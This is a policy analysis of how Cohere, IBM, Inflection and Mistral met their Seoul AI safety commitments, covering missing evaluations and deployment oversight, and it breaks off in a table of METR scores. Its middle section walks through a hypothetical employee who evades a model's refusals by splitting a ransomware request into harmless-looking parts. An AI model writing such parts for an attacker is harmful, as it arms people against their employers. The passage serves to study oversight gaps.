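Cohere promised in its framework to publish documentation of its models' abilities, test results and limitations. It also wrote that it tests new versions on benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text, and publishes the results.

The Command A+ model card has no BOLD score or other safety result. In it, Cohere Labs describes the model's design, languages, hardware needs and use of tools. The launch post covers speed, reasoning, image understanding and office work in similar detail, but also has no safety figures. Cohere describes a safeguard in the model documentation, where it says it filtered toxic or harmful content out of the training data.

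Cohere may well have run the tests and found no problem, but outsiders can't check whether Command A+ met its bright-line rule, so the rule loses its main advantage. Cohere could fix this by publishing safety scores for Command A+ and Command A Reasoning side by side, as it already does for performance results.

The compressed versions should get the same check. Cohere published the model at three levels of numerical precision and reports negligible differences in benchmark quality. But compression can affect some behaviours more than others, so a model that still solves the same problems may refuse slightly different requests. The most compressed version is the most important one to test, because Cohere recommends it for most uses.

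### New owners and an old framework

Cohere called the framework version 1.0 and promised to update it. The company posted about AI governance in December 2025, but no second version appears to be public. In June 2026 Cohere was still offering the framework to American government agencies through the reseller Carahsoft.

In April 2026 Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine, and Schwarz Group, an Aleph Alpha shareholder that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, committed $600 million, according to Fortune (2026). Cohere's shareholders will get 90 percent of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by The Logic. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reported that by November the merger was in its final stages and Cohere had completed its purchases of Aisle and a code-review start-up.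 Aleph Alpha did not sign the Seoul commitments, so Cohere should say whether its safety framework will cover the models that Aleph Alpha's researchers build.

Canada's government also plans to invest 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere at a valuation of nearly 36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. That would give it a stake of about 4.5 percent. The money will arrive in stages as Cohere meets milestones. The minister responsible for AI, Evan Solomon, would not disclose the terms but said that "jobs and revenue targets are key".

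This complicates the government's role as a trusted actor under the Seoul commitments, because Canada will now also profit if Cohere releases models quickly. But paying in stages gives the government unusual leverage as an investor. It could make one payment conditional on an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, which would cost very little compared with the investment.

Cohere has made progress on ordinary security. In May 2026 it obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which allows American federal agencies to use its models for sensitive work (Second Front, 2026). The approval concerns how well Cohere protects its systems and its customers' data, not what a model could help an attacker do. Two of Aisle's founders will take charge of information security and AI security research, which should strengthen the company further.

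Cohere has also become more ambitious. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the German news agency dpa that the company intends to keep up and compete at the technological frontier, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere*. Cohere's framework set aside the risks of highly capable models, which was easier to defend when the company was further from building one.

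### The five checks

Cohere's framework does fairly well on scope. It applies to the models Cohere sells now, including those behind the frontier, and it discusses private deployments openly. Its weakness is that the risk ratings assume a corporate customer, but Cohere has since made two capable models available to everyone.

Every significant new version of a model gets a final evaluation as it nears launch. A launch is easy to observe, but the framework does not define "significant" or set a timetable for evaluations after release. This may be why METR does not credit Cohere with specifying when or how often evaluations take place. The framework also does not require Cohere to start a dangerous capability evaluation, however capable a model becomes.

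Cohere fails the check on tests. BOLD covers only the first of the four harms Cohere lists, and the framework names no benchmark for malware or insecure code. The red teams and penetration testers could find serious problems, but they mainly look for ways to make the model or its software misbehave. To meet the Seoul commitments, Cohere would also have to measure how much the model could help a capable attacker.

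Cohere's bright line is a condition on release, but it is hard to accept as a threshold under the Seoul commitments. Cohere could argue that it counts, since the Seoul text doesn't specify the kind of threshold. But in Commitment II, signatories agreed to identify the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and a comparison with last year's model doesn't do that. It is therefore hard to imagine a result that would make Cohere abandon a model altogether.

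Cohere also fails on evidence, at least for Command A+. This would be the easiest failure to correct, because Cohere has already promised to publish safety results and its release rule depends on having them.

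## Keeping oversight of models that run on customers' own systems

Most of Cohere's customers run its models in their own computing environments. Cohere acknowledges in its documentation for Command A+ that it has no access to what people type in those cases. A bank that runs a model behind its own firewall, for example, also has no account that Cohere could close.

Cohere's safety framework leaves monitoring to the customers who run its models on their own systems. Cohere writes that it works with them so that they "understand and recognize their responsibility for implementing appropriate monitoring controls". The framework doesn't describe any such controls or ask customers to tell Cohere what they find.

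### Six ways to supply a model

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own API, an online connection through which a customer's software sends prompts and gets answers. The model stays on machines the developer controls. Cohere normally keeps logs of these prompts and answers for 30 days, and its safety staff may read them if they detect possible misuse.

Companies can also use Cohere's models through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Cohere's *Deployment Options*. Cohere doesn't receive prompts sent through these platforms, though their operators may monitor for abuse themselves. Google Cloud, which isn't one of these platforms, stores prompts sent to its own AI platform for up to 90 days to monitor for abuse. Its staff may read flagged prompts, and it can suspend customers. Customers can ask to opt out of having their prompts stored.

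A dedicated service gives each customer its own servers and chips, but the developer runs them. Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) describes the one it launched in January 2026. In a standard vault, Cohere's machines process readable prompts but don't keep them. In an encrypted vault, which was still in beta in August 2026, nobody at Cohere can read the prompts.

With a private cloud, the customer rents machines from a cloud company and runs the model itself. Some customers use an "air-gapped" data centre, which has no outside connection, so somebody has to physically carry in every update. Finally, some models have downloadable weights, which anyone can run without signing a contract.

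The table follows Cohere's own statements where it has made them. The other entries follow from who controls the machines.

| Arrangement | See prompts? | Block a user? | Patch a filter? | Withdraw the model? | Learn of an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Yes, usually for 30 days | Yes, by account | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its own logs |
| Third-party cloud platform | No, though the platform may | Through the platform | Through the platform | Through the platform | If the platform or customer reports it |
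| Dedicated service run by the developer | Standard vault: only during processing. Encrypted vault: no | Only the whole customer | Yes | Yes | From unusual traffic, or if the customer reports it |
| Customer's private cloud | No | No | Only if the customer installs the update | Only if the customer deletes it | If the customer reports it, or perhaps from usage totals |
| Isolated data centre | No | No | Only if someone carries the update in | Only if the customer deletes it | If the customer reports it |
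| Downloadable weights | No | No | No | Only from its own download page | From public reports |

Cohere generally cannot monitor private deployments, but some contracts let it receive the usage totals in the fourth row, such as how often customers use a model and how much text they send. A sudden overnight jump might indicate a stolen password, but the totals would not show what the thief asked for.

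Cohere offers its riskier product, North, only in deployments where it sees less of what customers do. North is a platform for AI agents that can search a company's files and carry out tasks with other software. Cohere's comparison of deployment options lists North as available privately, in Model Vault or on a mixture of private and public cloud, but not on the shared online service that keeps logs. This makes commercial sense, because an agent with access to a company's files handles that company's most sensitive data. It also means that Cohere is least likely to see misuse of North, even though North can do more than its other products.

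### Where government customers run the models

Much of Cohere's recent government business is in the lower half of the table. In July 2026 Cohere and Carahsoft (2026) announced an agreement to distribute Cohere's models and North across the American public sector. They advertised "zero data egress", meaning no data leaves the customer's site. They also said the products could run in classified environments and at "the tactical edge", which usually means close to military operations.

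That summer, Second Front and Cohere got North running in a portable data centre in the United Arab Emirates in under two hours, and they planned a full customer rollout later in the season. Cohere's work with Québec is at a much earlier stage. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* that the company would explore uses of AI in the province's public service.

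Cohere's FedRAMP High authorisation concerns data security and adds little oversight of how its models are used. Cohere got it by inheriting the approval held by Game Warden, a platform that Second Front runs for government software, and was listed in under 90 days without an agency sponsor. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Cohere will be able to see what officials ask the model to do.

### An employee who writes malware

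Suppose that a claims analyst at an insurance company wants to extort money from his employer. He asks the office AI assistant for a program that encrypts every shared file and destroys the backups. When the model refuses, he asks for the parts separately: a script that lists the files on a network drive, another that encrypts a folder and a third that deletes old backups. An honest IT department might want any of these, so the model writes them.

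If the insurer uses Cohere's API, the prompts pass through Cohere's machines. The refused request might raise an alarm, and a member of Cohere's safety team could then read the later prompts and see how the parts fit together. But the assistant probably sends everyone's prompts through one company account, so Cohere could identify the insurer but not Pell. Cohere could close the account, but that would cut off 4,000 people, so it would be better to call the insurer's security team, which could find Pell in its own records. If nothing raised an alarm, Cohere would delete the logs after 30 days and have none to check if an attack came two months later.

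In a private cloud, Cohere would see none of this. The insurer would have a better view than Cohere ever had, because it knows who Pell is, which files he can open and whether he resigned last week. According to *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* (Çelebi, 2025), North keeps audit trails and lets a company restrict who can use what. The October 2026 version, described in Cohere's *North 2*, added rate limits and user quotas, mainly to control costs. These limits wouldn't stop Pell, who needs only a few prompts, but the audit trail could expose him if somebody read it in time, and the insurer could then lock his account within minutes.

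It could also keep the incident secret. Cohere would then never learn that three innocent-looking requests had got round its model's refusals, and the same trick would work at the next company.

Pell could avoid both companies by renting two H100s with his own credit card and downloading Command A+. The cloud company would see only a customer paying for chips, and nobody might notice the attack until a colleague couldn't open a file. The insurer could still limit the damage by restricting Pell's access to files and keeping backups he couldn't reach. These precautions work against malware from any source, so they are worth having whatever the AI supplier does.

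Private deployment may therefore be the best of the three for supervising a single dishonest employee at a well-run company. This supports Cohere's view that employers are well placed to control misuse, but only where they monitor how employees use the model.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Banks and governments have sound reasons to keep a supplier from seeing their data. A bank's prompts might contain account details, planned takeovers or reports of suspected fraud, and a supplier that stored the prompts of every large bank would be an attractive target for thieves. A government also has to consider that a foreign supplier's courts might order it to hand over its records. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the company would have no readable prompts to hand over if a customer used the encrypted vault.

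Professional rules can also favor AI services that retain no data. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, considers such services generally more suitable for sensitive information. It also explains that suppliers keep logs to detect prohibited uses, such as generating malicious code. If a law firm chooses a service that keeps no logs, the firm and anyone its staff might harm lose some of that protection.

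Most importantly, secrecy hides patterns across customers. Suppose a criminal group has stolen passwords at 40 companies and sends three malicious prompts a month through each company's model. Each company's staff also send 200,000 honest prompts a month, and a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand. Each security team gets about 200 false alarms and at most three real ones, which it will probably dismiss with the rest. Someone who could compare alarms from all 40 companies would have up to 120 real ones. If many of the malicious prompts used nearly the same words, they would stand out even among 8,000 false alarms.

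Cohere's framework lists "unexpected post-deployment usage patterns" among the risks of deploying a model, but the company cannot see them in private deployments.

Cohere has also given up some visibility on machines it runs itself. Its data commitments of December 2025 say that it can't monitor for misuse "in the same way" if it keeps no prompts. It therefore allows this on its shared service only for business customers who make additional commitments about how they will use the models. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* says that Model Vault keeps no prompts by default, and mentions no additional commitments. Other suppliers are more cautious about their most capable products. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that customers may be unable to avoid data retention when they use some advanced features.

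Without storing any prompts, Cohere could recover some of the oversight it lost. A standard vault processes readable prompts, so a filter could check each one as it arrives and count how many it flags. The filter would probably catch crude attacks, but it would miss an attack spread over several days because nobody could go back and read the earlier prompts.

All of this assumes that the customer is honest. If a company's owners or a government agency decided to use a model for attacks, the people reading the audit trail would be the ones responsible for them. Cohere's best chance to prevent this is before delivery, when it can still refuse a suspicious customer, because it will have much less power afterwards. Its engineers help tailor each private installation, according to Cohere's *Private deployments*, so they should know roughly what the customer wants it for.

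### Refusals and filters

Refusals trained into a model work wherever the model runs, even in a sealed data centre, without requiring anything from the customer or revealing anything about them. Their main weakness, as Pell's example shows, is that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on the context it has been given. Someone can remove the context that would make a task look dangerous by splitting the task into separate conversations.

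A customer can also weaken the refusals without meaning to. Cohere's software for private use includes tools for retraining a model on the customer's own data, according to its *Private Deployment Overview*. An insurer might train the model on thousands of examples in which it always does what the claims department asks, and end up with a model that refuses less often. Cohere promises that it has no access to these retrained models, so it can't check them. It could instead give customers a small set of safety tests to run after every round of training, and have them agree not to use a model that scores below a set threshold.

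Refusals also depend on who trained the model. Model Vault now offers models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron, and North 2 lets customers bring their own. Cohere wrote its framework for its own models, so it should say what checks, if any, it runs on the others.

A developer can also ship filters in the same container as the model. A container is a package that holds everything needed to run the model. These filters can block a request and alert the customer's security team without sending anything outside the customer's systems. Cohere lists blocklists and classifiers among its protections, but for customers with isolated systems it says it focuses on fixing security flaws in the software. It doesn't say which misuse filters, if any, come with a private installation.

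When a filter runs on a customer's own system, an administrator can switch it off, and it can go out of date. Suppose researchers discover on 1 June a new way to trick the model. Cohere could update the filter on its own service by 3 June. A bank that tests every update for six weeks would have the new filter in mid-July, and an isolated site that accepts new software once a quarter might wait until September. Cohere could shorten these delays by shipping the filter separately from the model. The bank could then install a small update without rechecking that the model summarises its loan files correctly.

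### Signed weights and expiring licences

A signature proves that a model's files came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed them since. The publisher calculates a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. A customer calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. The check fails if even one weight has changed.

Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it signs all its Command models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group that Cohere helped found, presents signing as a way to build trust between model makers and users. *Position*, a machine-learning paper, reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how people obtain open models, and gives replacing a model with malware as one example of the risk.

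But while signing protects the customer, it doesn't protect the people a customer might harm. A genuine signature doesn't show how somebody uses the model. If Pell retrains Command A+ so that it never refuses, the signature no longer matches, but the model runs just as well. Signing does help oversight in one modest way, because an inspector can use it to confirm that a bank is running the version Cohere tested.

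An expiring licence would probably give Cohere little control over a model that a customer had already downloaded. Cohere's *Private Deployment* says that, under the current system, a private customer gets a licence key and a list of containers, and needs the key to download them. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* says the customer can then copy the package "anywhere you want", including to an isolated site. The instructions mention no further licence check when the model runs. If Cohere cancelled the key of a customer that misused the model, the customer would lose access to new versions and security fixes but could presumably keep running the old version.

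A developer could require a valid licence every time the model starts, even on systems with no internet connection. Cartesia, which sells speech models, gives customers with isolated systems a licence file to load by hand instead of checking in online. If Cohere issued licence files that expired after 90 days, it could ask customers about incidents before each renewal.

There are strong objections to licences that expire. A hospital could lose its system because someone forgot to renew a file, and a determined customer could probably remove the check or set back the system clock. Such licences would also restore the dependence on a supplier that many of Cohere's customers want to avoid. When it released Command A+, Cohere (2026) advertised "no licensing restrictions" and quoted a co-founder who wanted organisations to own their AI instead of renting it. It seems more realistic to let the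 model keep running after the licence expires but withhold support until the customer answers the questions.

### Logs, incident reports and audits

Cohere could get much of the information it lacks by asking for it in its contracts. A private customer could agree to keep its prompt logs for a year, name someone to read the alarms, and report serious misuse to Cohere within three days. The report wouldn't need to include any prompts. In Pell's case, the report could say that an employee had obtained working malware by splitting the request into three harmless parts, and that the model hadn't refused and the filter hadn't caught it. Cohere could then add that trick to its tests, and it would learn the insurer's name only from the insurer.

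This would also restore some of Cohere's ability to spot patterns across customers. If five companies reported the same trick in one month, Cohere could warn the other 295 or so. On its shared service, Cohere already accepts extra promises from customers in place of logs, so asking private customers for similar promises would not be a radical change. Individual contracts may well include such terms already, but the framework doesn't require them.

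A reporting duty reveals only the incidents that customers notice and are willing to admit. A bank might fear that a report would reach its regulator or the press. Cohere could encourage reporting by promising not to end a contract over an incident that the customer reported promptly.

Audits can show whether a customer does what it agreed to. An auditor could check that the filter is on and the signature matches, then enter a few malicious requests and time how long it takes someone to call about them. That last test is probably the most valuable, because a company can keep complete logs without anyone reading them.

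If each audit took one person a week, auditing all of Cohere's roughly 300 customers every year would require a manageable six or seven full-time staff. Cohere could start with the customers that use agents or have retrained the model. Banks already employ auditors who could do most of the work. Classified sites would have to use people with security clearance, who might be unable to tell Cohere what they found. Each audit would also reveal little about what happens months later.

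### Proving which software runs

Confidential computing can show a customer exactly which software handles its data, while keeping the data hidden from the machine's operator. Cohere uses it for the encrypted vault. As Cohere's *Security Model* and its list of common questions describe it, the process works roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so that even the person who runs the machine can't read it. An Nvidia chip in a matching secure mode runs the model.
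2. The hardware records fingerprints of the software in that area and signs them.
3. A verification service run by Intel compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.
4. The customer's software checks the result. Only then does it encrypt a prompt and send it. If anything differs, it refuses to connect.

Cohere can still see the amount and timing of traffic and which model it is for, and it can shut the vault down. It acknowledges remaining risks, including leaks through tiny differences in timing and attacks by someone with physical access to the chips. As of November 2026, encrypted vaults ran only in the United States.

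So far the technique protects customers from Cohere, but it could also help Cohere oversee customers. A misuse filter could run inside the protected area, check every prompt and release only a weekly count of alarms. The customer would know that no person could read its prompts, and Cohere would know that nobody had switched the filter off. The count would reveal almost nothing about a bank's business, but a jump from 14 alarms to 400 would give Cohere good reason to contact the bank. Cohere does not describe such a filter in its account of the encrypted vault.

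The same method could work on a customer's own hardware. Cohere would deliver the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine that had proved it was running the approved container, including the filter. An isolated site couldn't send this proof out, but it could keep the signed records for an auditor. Those records would fill the main gap in a yearly audit by showing which software had run between audits. This setup would be less secure than Cohere's own vault, since a dishonest customer would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack them.

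Even a perfect proof covers only the software, not the people who use it. A filter that fails to connect Pell's three requests will also fail to do so inside a protected area. As long as Cohere's best model, Command A+, is free to download, a customer that dislikes the filter, the reporting duty or the auditor can simply run it without them. Cohere could enforce these conditions only for a future model whose weights it doesn't publish, and it would have to decide to withhold them before the release.

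## What IBM and Inflection published instead of a framework

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments with a post of about 920 words on its existing governance. As of 6 December 2025, METR had recorded no response from Inflection, although Inflection had written a fairly strict safety policy in 2023.

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline and found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met every part of the promise. Three Western signatories had published no framework: Inflection, the French developer Mistral, and Nvidia, which had signed only three days before the deadline. In March, METR still listed all three as having no published framework. Cohere published its framework a day after the deadline.

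METR says IBM "summarized its existing AI governance practices" without publishing a framework for severe risks. METR still used the same wording in its list of 6 December 2025.

### IBM's post and the guide behind it

IBM published the post *Trustworthy AI at scale* on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Its full title calls it an "AI Safety and Governance Framework", but the text only offers "more details" on how IBM's existing governance fits the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments.

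More than a third of the post consists of ten bullet points about open-source projects and partnerships, such as a technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame. These are worthwhile, but none of them limits what IBM may build or release. Most of the rest refers to older IBM documents on ethics. The only part about how IBM makes a model is a list of four headings from IBM's *Responsible Use Guide*, which the company had published in October 2024 for businesses that use its Granite models. The guide fills in the four steps:

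1. **Data preparation.** IBM records where each dataset came from, and lawyers and governance staff review it before anyone may train on it. Filters remove hateful text, pirated material and malware.
2. **Training and alignment.** IBM trains the model to follow instructions, partly on artificial examples of safe answers that cover seven categories of harm, and then rewards it for answers people prefer.
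3. **Evaluation and screening.** IBM runs benchmarks during and after training. Its own staff and an outside company also try to make the model misbehave.
4. **Feedback.** IBM collects complaints and requests, and uses them to improve the model.

This is a sensible way to build a well-behaved office assistant. Removing malware from the training data also gives some protection that remains after someone downloads the model. But the guide mentions weapons only once, in a table of 39 risks at the end, where "creating plans to develop weapons or malware" is an example of dangerous use. IBM doesn't attach a test or safeguard to that example.

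### The five checks on IBM

| Check | What IBM offers in the post and guide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governance for all of IBM's AI, and four steps for Granite models at any level of ability | Passes |
| Trigger | Routine tests during and after training | Fails, because no event starts a test for severe risk |
| Test | General benchmarks, red teaming and a set of 1,402 hostile questions | Fails, because IBM describes no dangerous capability evaluation |
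| Consequence | Improvements in response to feedback | Fails, because no result stops training or release |
| Evidence | Model cards, technical reports and details of the training data | Partly passes, but with nothing on severe risk |

IBM does well on scope because, like Cohere, it wrote about the models it sells. The hostile questions are the closest thing to a test for severe harm. They cover violence and "harmful information", among other subjects, but they measure whether a model gives a bad answer, not whether that answer would help anyone build a weapon.

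The most important omission is a risk threshold. IBM writes in the guide that there will always be some risk and that reducing it "does not mean zero risk". That is true, which is why companies are asked in the Seoul text to state how much risk is too much. In February 2025 IBM stated no such level for any severe harm, and no condition under which it would stop developing a model or decline to release one. Neither was on its page about Granite's safety in November 2026.

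### What IBM does have

IBM's AI Ethics Board, renamed the Responsible Technology Board by July 2026, reviews and decides on the company's ethics policies, research and products, so it could presumably stop a model. Its two chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to a car's brakes, which they say exist to let the driver go faster. Brakes can do that only because they can also stop the car, but IBM didn't explain on its governance page in July 2026 what would make the board stop a model.

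The company also gives away Granite Guardian, a family of models that check the prompts and answers of other models. Guardian outputs "yes" if it finds a harm and "no" if it doesn't. The versions in the guide check for bias, hate, profanity, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour, jailbreaking and answers that the customer's documents don't support. There is no separate category for weapons, though a customer can describe an additional risk for Guardian to detect. Like Nvidia's guardrails, Guardian has no effect when people run a model without installing it.

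IBM is unusually open about training data. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, IBM earned points for naming its web crawler, explaining how websites can opt out, and disclosing that it doesn't train Granite on customers' prompts. By November 2026, IBM was advertising in *Granite trust, safety and security* that it ranked first in that index. These disclosures mostly address copyright and privacy. They could also help with severe risk, because an outside biologist could check the list of sources for virology, but would still have to test what the model had learned from it.

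ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. IBM obtained certification for its Granite language models after an audit by the firm Schellman that took under three months and found no failures to meet the standard, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

The audit covered the policies, data practices and safeguards in IBM's management system. An auditor might pick a dataset and look for the approver's signature, then ask how IBM screens a model for weaknesses and check that the screening took place. These checks are useful because plenty of companies write procedures that nobody follows, but an auditor can do them without finding out what the model can do. If IBM's procedure doesn't test whether Granite will help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that IBM followed the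 procedure perfectly and still not know whether Granite will.

A certificate for the process and a test of the model would work well together. If IBM wrote a dangerous capability evaluation into its procedures, Schellman could check each year that IBM had run it and acted on the result. Most of the companies with published frameworks cannot offer a check like this.

### Whether small enterprise models need more

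There is a good case that they don't. The Granite 3.0 language models in the guide have at most 8 billion parameters. IBM reports that the largest took 832,102 chip-hours to train. If the chips were H100s that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for Nvidia's chips, the total is:

832,102 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra and about an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who wanted to use an AI model to cause harm could download a much stronger one.

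European regulators make a similar distinction. IBM has signed the EU's code of practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code's safety chapter commits signatories to create, carry out and update a safety framework, but the European Commission considers that chapter relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A developer whose largest model is Granite 3.0 8B would therefore probably not need a framework under the code.

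IBM also has a more general argument, which Christina Montgomery, then chair of its ethics board, gave to reporters in Seoul in the week of the summit. She said that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, and that an algorithm that scores credit applications is not fundamentally different from one that recommends restaurants (Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*). On this view, a threshold based on a model's abilities is misplaced, because the danger comes from how the model is used.

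I think this approach works for a credit-scoring product but fails for a downloadable language model. IBM knows what a bank will do with a credit-scoring product, but it can't know what people will do with Granite, which has been downloaded more than 30 million times. A safety framework concerns the worst of those uses. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single chip, so a lack of hardware would stop almost nobody.

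The argument from size is also temporary and has to be made again, with figures, for each generation of models, because training methods improve. A model of 8 billion parameters in 2026 can do things that needed a far larger one in 2023. IBM wrote in the guide that it expected Granite to become the "bedrock" for AI agents in large companies. By November 2026, IBM's signing instructions covered Granite 5.0, two generations after the models in the guide.

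IBM is probably right that the Granite models of 2024 were harmless by the standards of the Seoul text, but it should still have published a page explaining why. The page could have given the training compute of its largest model and that model's score on a quick test such as WMDP, then promised full evaluations before any model passed 10²⁵ FLOP. IBM has in effect accepted that condition in Europe by signing the code, so making the same promise to everyone else would have taken little extra effort. That promise would have given IBM a threshold as clear as Magic's, and its present models would not have reached it.

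### Inflection's promises of 2023

Inflection made its first safety promises while it was trying to build some of the most capable models in the world. On 21 July 2023, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments to the White House. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection promised to have outside experts attack its models, publish the models' known limitations, and share findings about dangerous abilities with governments and other companies.

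Three months later the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas before the Bletchley summit, and published the results in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Inflection's answer, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), is dated 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Although it predates the Seoul commitments, it answers them better than the document IBM wrote after signing them.

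The central rule is that failing Inflection's internal evaluation standards "will bar a model from launch". An in-house safety team ran the evaluations, and Inflection described it as independent of the people who built the product and able to delay a launch or scrap a feature. METR finds no condition for halting deployment in the frameworks of Magic, Cohere or Nvidia, but Inflection had an explicit one more than a year before the deadline.

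Inflection had also begun to investigate whether its models presented a biosecurity risk and was extending the work to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Tripwire" systems alerted staff when a user seemed to be systematically trying to get around the safeguards, and the safety team could then block that user. Each new model was to come with safety documentation.

The policy has gaps. The standards it spells out concern harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, and Inflection did not say how much help with a weapon would count as failure. The policy also barred failing models only from public launch, so they could stay in use inside the company, and it did not require Inflection to pause development. Still, Inflection could have turned the policy into a respectable safety framework in perhaps two pages by adding a threshold and a rule for pausing.

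### From Bletchley to Seoul

Inflection was a serious contender at the time. In late 2023, it claimed that its new model, Inflection-2, was the second most capable in the world after GPT-4, according to Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals*.

On 19 March 2024 Inflection announced that two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start a new AI division at Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that around 70 staff went as well. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to compensate its investors, according to a Reuters report cited in Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). In its announcement, *The new Inflection* (2024), the company said it would concentrate on adapting AI models for commercial customers.

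Inflection signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May, nine weeks after these events. It already had a new chief executive, Sean White, and a new business plan when it promised to publish a framework within nine months. It therefore can't fairly plead that its circumstances changed, as a company could if it signed as a frontier developer and later ran out of money.

It is unclear why Inflection signed. It had taken part in the White House commitments and the Bletchley summit, so joining the next set of commitments may have seemed natural. It also still had a product to sell that depended on trust. In October 2024 it launched Inflection 3.0, a system for large companies, with Intel expected to be an early customer (White, 2024, *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*). Inflection had not published a framework by the end of February 2025.

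### Whether Inflection left the frontier

White gave his clearest account in a Tech Brew interview published on 28 March 2025, *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. He said Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and that pursuing AGI was a distraction for the company. But he also called Inflection one of seven leading companies in building frontier models, and said it was still producing models with more parameters than its earlier ones.

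Inflection could have kept White's promise and still trained a model that California would regulate. About 32,000 H100s could reach the state's threshold for a frontier model in three months, and a cluster that size is roughly a sixteenth of the smaller system White ruled out.

It probably hasn't. In August 2026 Observer reported that Inflection had about 60 staff and had raised no new funding since the Microsoft deal. Inflection's research page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, describes the company as "one of the original frontier LLM creators", which sounds like a description of the past. The work listed there includes fine-tuning and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

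The documents Inflection has published since Seoul concern the people who use Pi, its chatbot. Inflection last updated its content moderation policy in December 2025. Its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* restricts Pi to adults and says the chatbot may direct a person in crisis to sources of help, or pause the conversation so that they take a break.

These are the right concerns for Pi. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) launched Pi Journeys, which supports people who are becoming parents, caring for a relative or changing careers, and some of them will be in distress. Pi is more likely to cause harm by handling those conversations badly than by explaining virology. But protecting users does not fulfil the commitment Inflection made in Seoul, and the company appears not to have published a framework for severe risks by August 2026.

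### How to close a promise

Inflection might say that the commitments apply only to frontier models and that it no longer trains any. Its duties to set thresholds and test against them would then not apply unless it returned to large training runs. I find that reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the missing framework, because the promise to publish one applied anyway. Nor does it excuse Inflection's silence. Someone at a bank comparing suppliers can find Inflection on the British government's list beside OpenAI and Anthropic, but has no way of knowing that its duties on thresholds and testing may not currently apply.

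The Seoul text has no procedure for leaving. It does commit signatories to explain changes in their approach publicly, and one short notice would have been enough:

> Inflection AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. We do not train frontier models and have no plans to. Our largest model used [figure] FLOP. We will publish a safety framework before we start any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Until then, our 2023 policy applies to every model we release, and [name] is responsible for it. We still protect the weights of our earlier models, and Microsoft is responsible for the copies it licensed. We have asked the UK government to link to this notice from its list of signatories.

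Inflection's old model weights still need protecting even though the company has left the AI race. White told Tech Brew that Microsoft had licensed Inflection's code and intellectual property and "had to make a copy", so two companies have had material to guard since March 2024. It is also unclear whether Inflection's 2023 policy still applies. As of August 2026, the company appeared neither to have withdrawn the policy nor to have confirmed it, and it is unclear how many of the safety team who were supposed to enforce it stayed.

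Writing such a notice would take an afternoon, but a company may have commercial reasons not to. White was still presenting Inflection to the business press as a leader in frontier models a year after the founders left, and few chief executives want to announce that their company has stopped training them. The government could have made disclosure easier by asking every signatory once a year whether it still trained frontier models and publishing the answers beside their names.

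### Mistral

Mistral has less excuse than either company, because it still competes to build leading models. METR listed it without a framework in March 2025 and again in the copy of 6 December 2025. Mistral has now signed the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter commits it to having a framework if one of its models counts as a systemic risk, whatever it does about the Seoul text. But Mistral could have a framework without making it public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, still advised Mistral to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure".

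## What independent scores of these frameworks show

Two organisations have compared the twelve published frameworks. METR recorded which of nine elements each one contains, and researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave each one a mark out of 100. Cohere's framework ranks below Magic's and Nvidia's in both comparisons. METR found more of the nine elements in Magic's framework than in Nvidia's, but SaferAI gave Nvidia's the higher mark.

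### METR's nine elements

The table shows what METR found in December 2025. It published no totals, so the last row simply counts its entries.

| Element | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 | Magic | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
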